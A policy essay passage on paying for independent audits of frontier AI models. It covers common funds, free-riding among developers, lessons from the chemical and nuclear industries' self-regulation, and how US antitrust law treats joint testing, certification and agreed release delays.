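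Both teams thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the influence of fees. A large audit firm has thousands of clients and can lose many of them after one scandal. AI testers have only a handful of clients, and courts have not settled whether outsiders can sue them over a bad report. The pressures that seem to keep financial auditors honest are therefore weaker in AI testing. The two studies also compared only auditors whom the client paid, so they cannot show what would change if someone else paid them.

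The audit system for English local government is much closer to a common fund. The councils' association set up a company, Public Sector Audit Appointments, and nearly all councils have opted in. The company appoints each participating council's auditor, sets the fee, collects it from the council and pays the audit firm.

A single council therefore cannot pick a lenient auditor or threaten to drop a strict one. But the scheme kept fees low, and a government-commissioned review in 2020 judged them at least 25% below what the work required. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only about 1% of the audits due that year. Staff shortages and stricter quality rules also contributed to the delays. The case shows how a low budget can weaken oversight even when the client does not choose the auditor. An AI fund could avoid this by letting testers estimate what an adequate test costs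 and publishing the difference between that estimate and what the fund paid.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that banning fees that depend on the result is necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct financial dependence.

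It lists several possible payers, including insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy administered by an industry or independent body. It describes payment by insurers or regulators as particularly promising but recommends no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. That caution is reasonable given the mixed results from finance and the single experiment in Gujarat. Since then, the trend has mostly been toward direct contracts, which OpenAI's November agreements and the White House accord both rely on.

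*Frontier AI Auditing* says that as long as developers pay for audits, no audit firm should depend on one client for a material share of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Frontier AI auditors would find such limits very hard to meet. If a firm worked only for six frontier developers and earned the same from each, each would provide 16.7% of its income. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%, so it would have to find other customers. The paper says AI may need a higher limit but does not specify one.

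A common fund would formally solve this problem by becoming the tester's client, but the tester might then get all its income from one source. A sensible rule would attribute the fund's payments to its contributors in proportion to their contributions. If one developer provided 30% of the fund, 30% of the tester's income from the fund would count as coming from that developer.

Several of the other recommendations deal with channels that pooling leaves alone:

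- Lead auditors should hold no direct shares in a company they audit. Other members of the team should disclose any they hold, since a complete ban might exclude too many experts.
- People should wait before moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. Where that would be too restrictive, a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit without leading it.
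- If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.
- An oversight body should check the auditors, for instance by giving a second auditor the same access and having it repeat the work.

The recommendation on refused access is especially useful for a voluntary fund, which cannot compel a developer to open its systems. If a developer gives the fund's tester five days instead of the agreed 30, the tester can report that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. That conclusion counts against the developer even if the fund has no other penalty, but only if the tester is free to publish it.

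### Whether philanthropic money has its own slant

A tester that refuses developers' money needs other funders, who may also have strong views about AI. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI catastrophes. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing testing groups too close to the leading developers.

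One complaint is that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

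METR's reply largely answers the charge that developers pay for its conclusions, but it does not address the charge about effective altruism, which concerns people's beliefs and social ties. Curi does not report that a donor has influenced any particular finding.

If philanthropic money biases testers, it probably affects what they study more than what they find. A donor who fears that AI will escape human control will pay for tests of deception before tests of bad medical advice. Donors might also prefer alarming results to reassuring ones, unlike developers. METR has published at least one result that was awkward for people who expect AI to transform the world quickly. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. This counts against the idea that METR publishes only what worried donors would like to hear, though one result cannot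 rule out donor influence.

A common fund that combined money from companies and donors, as the AI Safety Fund does, could balance the pressures from the two groups. It could also cap the share any one donor provides and publish the topics it declined to fund. Neither measure would change testers' friendships or beliefs, and a fund that excluded everyone with such ties would have few experts left to hire.

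### Influence that payment rules do not reach

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much control a developer can have over investigators it does not pay. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed METR and Redwood Research to see data on only one week of the operation. A common fund could have paid for a much larger team, but that team would still have had only one week of data.

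Publication terms also vary without any change in payment. METR charged no fee for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol or for its joint assessment of four developers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve METR's whole report. For the joint assessment, METR negotiated better terms. It gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control.

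Testers also depend on a developer's employees to explain what they are examining. In October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers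 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the people it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

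Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and that employees no longer know what is allowed. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the assessors it signed in November.

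Even if OpenAI was entirely justified in dismissing an employee who had worked with METR, his colleagues may answer the next tester's questions more cautiously, and the tester might never learn what it missed. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so paying it from a common fund would have made no difference.

The three careers also show how easily people move between testers and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Korbak and colleagues. Such moves bring useful knowledge into a developer's safety team, but the prospect of one also gives a tester's staff a reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer, whoever pays for the test.

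A fund's access agreement could reduce the risk to employees by naming who may speak to testers, listing what they may share and letting them take disputes to someone outside their own management. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, and a fund could extend that protection to the employees who help them. Written rules would also help the developer, which could point to the rule an employee had broken.

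## Who pays and who benefits without paying

A common fund with good access rules will still fail if too few developers pay into it. Some of what the fund buys also helps developers that contribute nothing, so each developer may hope to free-ride on its rivals' contributions.

### What outsiders can use and what the payer keeps

Once a tester publishes a method, any developer can use it. Warnings about shared dangers are just as hard to restrict to paying members, and members would often want non-members to have them. For example, if a jailbreak works on several companies' models, an attacker who fails with a member's model can switch to a non-member's.

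AI developers also depend on shared public trust. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more stock-market value after a Ford or Chrysler recall than the recalling company did. A serious accident with one developer's model could similarly hurt the others, and tests that prevent the accident protect them all.

Other benefits stay with the developer that pays. A test of Developer A's model shows A which flaws to fix but does little for Developer B. A certificate that the model passed may help A win customers, and the fund can refuse to certify a company that has not paid. The fund can also reserve its secret test questions for members' models. Free-riding is therefore a bigger threat to a fund that mainly pays for published research, such as the AI Safety Fund, than to one that mainly tests its members' models.

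### A fund with five developers

Suppose five developers of equal size each decide whether to put $1 into a common fund. Each dollar produces published methods, warnings and public trust worth 30 cents to every developer, whether or not that developer contributed. A dollar therefore creates $1.50 of total benefit, but the developer that contributed it gets only 30 cents.

| Developers that pay | Net result for each payer | Benefit to each non-payer |
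|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.70 | $0.30 |
| 2 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| 3 | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| 4 | +$0.20 | $1.20 |
| 5 | +$0.50 | No non-payers |

If all five developers pay $1, each gets back $1.50. But whatever the others do, each developer is 70 cents better off not paying, because it saves $1 and loses only the 30 cents that its own dollar would have earned it. If all five reason this way, nobody pays.

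Four developers can still keep a fund going. Each pays $1 and gets back $1.20, a gain of 20 cents. If one left, the other three would get back only 90 cents each and would have good reason to stop paying. The fund would then collapse, and the developer that left would lose its 20-cent gain.

The fifth developer has no such reason to pay. It gets $1.20 without paying if it stays out and only 50 cents net if it joins. A fund with all five members is unstable because any one of them could leave and count on the other four to continue. Each developer would like to be the one outside, so they could spend years waiting for each other to join.

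The example assumes that developers know what testing is worth to them, can see who has paid, and pay either a fixed sum or nothing. It also assumes that members quit once they are losing money, which is doubtful. If the three remaining members accepted a loss of 10 cents each while they waited for the fourth to return, the fourth would get 90 cents of benefit without paying and would be better off for having left.

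The 30-cent figure is invented, and the result depends on it. At 40 cents, three payers would be enough, and the other two developers could benefit without paying. At 20 cents, the developers would only break even if all five paid.

Large and small developers may also benefit unequally from a shared fund. Suppose each dollar the fund spends brings 70 cents of benefit to one large developer and 20 cents to each of four small ones. If all five paid equal fees, a small developer could at best break even, so the fund charges each member in proportion to its benefit. To raise $5, it charges the large developer $2.33 and each small one 67 cents.

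The large developer and two small ones can then sustain a fund, because each gets back $1.10 for every dollar it pays. The four small developers cannot sustain one without the large developer, because each would get back only 80 cents per dollar. A developer that gained more than $1 from each dollar spent on testing would pay for some testing even if nobody else did.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

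In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association required no outside checks and, in the programme's first decade, expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes.

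In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm. They were more confident that it had not sped up members' progress.

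Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, which fits the example, since they had more to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than similar rivals were also more likely to join. A member could pay its dues and benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The same could happen in an AI fund if a developer paid on time but gave its testers late or limited access.

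In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise King and Lenox for relying on poor production data and on the few plants that changed status. Their own study of 2,735 plants accounted more fully for which companies choose to join, but it found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size either. In some of their estimates, toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9%.

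The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year per 100 plants. Using a second method, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion is hard to hide and immediately costs the owner money.

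Responsible Care also seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. The harm to those companies grew after the Bhopal disaster and shrank after Responsible Care began. The programme appears to have reduced the damage that members' accidents did to the wider industry, and non-members shared this benefit without paying for it.

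Together, these studies suggest that an industry can regain public trust without reducing the pollution that helped destroy it. That is a real danger for an AI fund. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that bodies like SAFA would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions just to answer public concern.

Responsible Care required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed small improvements,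 but an AI fund should not expect much from certificates unless failing a test has consequences.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its founding chairman called each plant operator "a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King). Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

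The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that a team of about 20 inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks at the plant. About two thirds of the team were on loan from the industry, and they could not inspect their own utility. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5.

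Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. The public never saw the grades, but INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems. King and Lenox note that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one such case.

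Utilities also have money at stake in each other's safety. ANI, which sells them liability insurance, covers up to $500 million per site, and all operators of commercial reactors share any liability above that through extra premiums. The industry's main property insurer can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*.

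Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the government regulator, argues that a US plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. If so, a utility that stayed out to save its fee would lose far more than it saved. Members also benefit directly from INPO's advice, for example when it helps them avoid an emergency shutdown. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president, estimates that recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million.

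Researchers can't easily prove how much safer INPO has made reactors. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins at once, there are no outsiders to compare with the members. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare for a good safety record to prove how much INPO has helped. But INPO shows that an industry can keep every established operator in a demanding inspection scheme for more than four decades.

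King and Lenox list several advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It had fewer members, government regulation reduced competition among them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a utility that ignored the inspectors. Frontier developers are an even smaller group than nuclear utilities, but they compete hard, do not insure one another, and have no comparable regulator behind their voluntary schemes.

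Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the government would oversee small reactors. New AI developers could easily give a similar reason for not joining.

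### Developers outside the current bodies

No voluntary AI body includes all the main frontier developers. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no announcement of a new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

| Company | In the Frontier Model Forum | Signed the White House accord | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
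| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceX | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for free-riding, because these Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. They can use whatever methods the American developers publish. If one of their models caused a disaster, American developers would probably share the blame. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the oil spill commission made a similar point about drilling when it said that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its worst performers.

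A company that stays outside an industry body is not always free-riding. Aidan Gomez of Cohere says he accepts the need for guardrails, and that the dispute is "over who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reports. It is unfair to accuse a company of refusing to pay for a body that would not let it help write the rules. Makers of open-weight models also contribute to testing, because testers can study their models without asking permission.

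Delay may cost a frontier developer much more than the fee. If a new model would earn an extra $1 billion a year, waiting 30 days for tests would cost about $82 million, compared with $2 million for the fund. A company that skips the tests avoids both costs and can win customers while its rivals wait. Apollo Research's proposal to test intermediate versions would reduce this advantage.

### Getting the others to pay

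The five developers in the example could sign a contract that requires them to pay only if all five sign. A developer that refused would then get nothing instead of $1.20, so it should prefer to sign and gain 50 cents. But the threat to fund nothing is not very believable, because the other four could abandon the contract, start their own fund and still gain 20 cents each.

A contract that needs all five developers' signatures also lets any one of them block the fund. Mark Zuckerberg has already opposed a standards body, so a plan that depends on Meta's signature could be delayed for a long time. It would be better to start the fund once four developers have committed for several years, and to accept one free rider.

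In the example, a developer that pays a dollar gets 30 cents back from it, so it loses 70 cents. If only members could get a certificate, and it were worth more than 70 cents to each of them, all five developers would be persuaded to join, whatever the others did. With a certificate worth 80 cents, the fifth developer would gain $1.30 by joining the other four and $1.20 by staying out.

The certificate's value depends on whether customers trust it. Barnett and King explain that membership is a believable signal when joining is too costly for weak companies, a credible outsider checks compliance, and customers can reward individual companies. The fund should therefore award certificates for passing tests, not for paying fees. It could also sell tests to non-members at a price that includes a fair share of the development costs, so they contribute without having to join. Competition law limits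 how far members may shut rivals out.

If federal agencies bought only tested models, much as Thomas suggests, a developer would pay $2 million to keep a government contract worth $50 million. The rule could also cover open-weight models, because a company that hosts a Chinese model and sells access to it would need to have it tested before bidding on a federal contract. It would not cover people who download the model for their own use.

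Insurers could set a similar condition, as they seem to do for nuclear plants. But nuclear operators must carry liability cover under the federal Price-Anderson Act, which makes their participation in INPO less voluntary than it looks. Frontier developers have no comparable duty to insure, so they could respond to a strict insurer by going uninsured.

A levy would make all five developers pay, and each would gain 50 cents compared with having no fund. The would-be free rider would lose most, because its gain would fall from $1.20 to 50 cents. A developer that values testing less than the others has a better reason to object. If it gained only 15 cents from each dollar in the fund, it would get back 75 cents for the dollar it had to pay.

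A levy could also miss a company that trains its models abroad and gives the weights away. Others would have to pay to test its models, but that need not be expensive. At $2 million a test, testing four important open-weight models a year would cost $8 million, or about $1.3 million for each of six contributors. That looks worth paying for early warning of what anyone who downloads the weights could do with them.

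## What competition law allows

A common fund depends on agreements between rival developers, and such agreements are a main concern of competition law (antitrust law in the US). The measures that would bring in free riders also carry the most legal risk. Developers can share a test method with little risk of a lawsuit, but they could face serious legal trouble if they agree to shut out an uncertified rival or to hold back their models.

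### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to delay its model after a worrying test does not break it.

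Courts apply one of two standards, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. If competitors fix prices or divide up customers, a court will not ask whether the price was fair or the motive good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects in roughly three steps:

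1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

Safety does not automatically count as a benefit in the second step. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. A common fund would therefore do better to argue that it gives customers reliable information about models, or provides more testing for the same money, than to argue that competition makes AI dangerous.

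Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $240 a year each, and a jury finds that an agreement between developers made the service worth 5% less. The loss is $12 per subscriber, or $240 million in total, and the award is $720 million. Even a 1% chance of that outcome has an expected cost of $7.2 million, more than three times the $2 million a developer might pay into a fund. So a company's lawyers may well object to a fund even if they expect it to be legal.

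### Sharing methods and money

Sharing test methods is the kind of cooperation least likely to break competition law. When the Frontier Model Forum publishes a scale for rating jailbreaks, anyone can use it, and each developer still decides for itself what to build and release and how much to charge.

The antitrust risk grows if developers agree not to test more strictly than the shared method requires. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to avoid competing over pollution controls. The carmakers settled. Members of an AI fund should stay free to run stricter tests of their own and advertise the results.

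Paying into an independently run fund is nearly as safe legally, since it avoids duplicated work and does not interfere with members' products. But a fund that bases its fees on members' computing power or capital spending would need confidential figures from each of them, and it should not share those figures with the other members. Members should also be free to pay for extra tests, because an agreement to spend nothing on testing beyond the fund's fee would be an agreement to limit safety work.

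Competitors that work together through a separate legal body can still break competition law. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court held that American football teams were still separate competitors when they licensed their logos through a jointly owned company. A fund run by independent directors carries less legal risk than one whose board consists of its contributors' executives, because rivals are not making its decisions together.

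### Buying tests together

Buyers can form a cartel just as sellers can. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay California beet growers. But joint buying often saves money without harming suppliers, and courts usually weigh its effects.

American hospitals are a close comparison because they also compete for scarce specialists and hire them through outside firms. A group of Florida hospitals took bids from temporary nursing agencies and jointly chose preferred ones. In 1998, a federal appeals court declined to treat this as illegal in itself. Arizona's hospital association set uniform rates for temporary nurses, and in 2007 the Justice Department sued, alleging that the association had pushed rates below the competitive level. The association settled and agreed to stop.

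An AI fund that took bids from testers would be more like the Florida hospitals. Five developers who agreed never to pay more than $1.5 million for a test that costs $2 million to do properly would be more like the Arizona hospitals, and the testers would have to do worse work or lose money.

Until 2023, federal antitrust guidelines for health care included a rough test for joint buying. The antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a group that made less than 35% of all purchases of a product and spent less than 20% of its members' revenue on it. Frontier developers would easily meet the revenue limit, since $2 million spent on testing is 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. They would probably exceed the purchase limit, because together they buy most frontier testing. The safest course is for testers to set their own fees and for members to remain free to hire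 testers outside the fund.

A shared evaluator contract raises fewer problems if it covers notice, access and publication but leaves each developer and tester to negotiate the price. Testers can also adopt a common standard on access, as METR and others have done with AEF-1, but if they agreed on a minimum fee to protect quality, they would be restricting price competition, as the engineers did.

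### Sharing results on unreleased models

Rivals can learn from an unreleased model's test results what the model can do and when it is likely to appear. Suppose a fund tells all its members that Developer A's model failed a biology test and needs six more weeks of work. Developer B then knows it can delay its own launch or keep its prices up without losing customers to A. Courts usually weigh the effects of such exchanges, and they worry most when the market has few companies, as frontier AI does, and the information is recent and specific, as these test results are.

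When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. An outside tester can avoid most of the legal risk by giving each developer its own results in private, as METR did in its joint assessment of four companies. If the tester finds a weakness that affects everyone, it can warn the other developers without saying whose model revealed the weakness or when that model will be released.

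### Shutting out uncertified rivals

Industry bodies have used safety standards against competitors before, and three Supreme Court cases show where the limits are.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner based on tests that were not objective and were influenced by its competitors. It also alleged that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner. The US Supreme Court held that this would be illegal if the manufacturer could prove it.

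*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code. An executive at the leading maker of a safety device was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He and the chairman helped write a question to the society, and the chairman drafted the answer. The company's salespeople used the answer to suggest that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The Court held the society itself liable.

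In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire code that many governments adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to treat this as ordinary lobbying and let stand the verdict for a maker of plastic conduit.

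The burner case is especially relevant because Google, Amazon and Microsoft both develop models and rent computing power to other developers. If they agreed not to host any model without the fund's certificate, they would be in much the same position as the gas companies. The boiler case shows a risk for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose founders would help decide when a competitor's model needs testing.

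Excluding a rival is not always illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not illegal in itself unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed in order to compete. A certificate may be something rivals need if every insurer, hospital and cloud company demands it, but not if it only impresses a few customers. The fund therefore has less freedom to withhold a certificate that gives companies a strong reason to join.

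A fund can still use certificates if non-members can buy its tests on fair terms. It should publish its criteria, keep competitors' employees out of decisions about individual models, and have an independent person hear appeals. Each customer should decide for itself whether to require a certificate.

### Agreeing to wait for the tests

Agreements to hold back models carry the most legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

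Courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal in themselves. Felstead sees little legal risk if each developer decides alone whether to pause, and a high risk if they all sign a formal pact. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. Verification and penalties for leaving would make a pact more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

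A narrower promise, in which each member releases a model only after that model has passed testing, is more likely to survive a legal challenge. It sets a minimum quality without stopping a rival from releasing a model that is ready. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the case usually cited against output limits, also gives it some support. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college sport cannot exist without some agreed rules, and developers could argue that a trustworthy certificate also depends on agreed rules. They might well lose, since they already sell models without a certificate. No court appears to have decided a similar case.

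Ordinary access terms raise the same problem. A fund would work much better if every member gave testers a model 30 days before release, but rivals that agree on 30 days may also be agreeing on a minimum delay before release. A safer contract would count the time testers spend on intermediate versions during training toward the 30 days. It would also let a developer release a model before testing was finished, and let the fund announce that testing was incomplete.

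### Protections already available

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) is the most useful existing protection for a common fund. It guarantees that courts judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing also pay only actual damages if they lose. In the subscriber example, this limit cuts the award from $720 million to $240 million. According to Felstead, the definition of a joint venture covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

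Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the NCRPA suits AI poorly because researchers at different companies often need to cooperate quickly, without a formal contract. That criticism is fair when companies need to share an urgent warning about a new jailbreak, but it hardly applies to a common fund, which would have a written agreement and months to prepare it.

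The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pact to delay releases. Since 2004 it has also covered standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part in them.

Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both procedures often take months, according to Just Security, though in 2020 the agencies promised to answer within seven days for collaborations on COVID-19. A favourable letter would reassure a fund's members about federal enforcement, but it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

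Thomas would use the Defense Production Act to start a voluntary version of his self-regulatory body. The act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and officials must supervise the meetings. In 2020 the government set up such an agreement for the supply of medical equipment. The defence covers only conduct within the approved plan, so members that started to discuss prices would lose it.

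Encouragement from officials does not on its own exempt an agreement from competition law. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend their scheme to support petrol prices by arguing that the government had known about and accepted it. Companies that signed the White House accord therefore cannot assume that it protects whatever they agree among themselves.

A legal duty to test would remove most of these problems. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with each other. A levy that funds a public tester would have the same advantage, because developers would not have to agree on anything.

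### The Banks and Schiff bill

The most relevant bill in the U.S. Congress is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks's office presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. In *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), Schiff's office also argues that legal uncertainty discourages competitors from working together on testing.

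The bill would protect companies that share information or help each other to deal with six kinds of security risk. Just Security lists these as:

- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious threats to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI
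- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that let outsiders gain access and cause them.

Companies could even coordinate delays in developing or releasing models if they notified the Justice Department first. An earlier amendment that Representative Bob Latta proposed in the U.S. House (2026) would have required them to notify the FTC as well.

A joint test of whether models help with biological weapons would fit well within the bill's protection, but a test for bias or made-up facts would not. Certificates are a harder case because the bill requires a company to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, and developers would also use certificates to sell their models. A fund that wanted the bill's protection might have to keep its security tests separate from its certificates.

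The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company has to prove in court that it qualifies and may still face an expensive lawsuit. The defence would not cover price-fixing or market allocation, according to PolicyRisk, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the conduct. The Justice Department could do so even when the companies had acted in good faith, if their cooperation was likely to increase the risks it was supposed to reduce.

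Two contributors to Just Security conclude that companies would be very unlikely to abuse the bill. They are not neutral, since they work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill. They are probably right about price-fixing, which is easy to recognise, but it could be hard to tell a delay that protects the public from one that suits three leading developers commercially.

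The bill has support from both parties but has made little progress. The U.S. House version (2026) has nine sponsors, including Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk records no votes on the Senate bill.

### Guidance since December 2024

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace the guidelines, and several groups asked for advice on AI safety.

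In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the update. Just Security noted in August that they had issued nothing on AI security, and no new guidance seems to have appeared since.

Restoring the old text would give limited help to a fund that included all the leading American developers, because the fund would probably not qualify for either of the relevant "safety zones." The main zone covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and the zone for research required at least three comparable independent efforts outside the group. A fund outside both zones could still be legal, but its members would have to argue that it was.

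Cybersecurity shows both the value and limits of agency guidance. In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law, so in December 2015 Congress passed a statute protecting such sharing.

### Whether the law really deters joint testing

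Researchers and developers who want clearer rules argue that the uncertainty itself does harm, because even a company that would win in court may decide that cooperation is not worth a lawsuit. Just Security reports that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation, and that employees of several developers say privately that their lawyers' caution is a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. Smaller companies have less money for lawyers and may be even more cautious.

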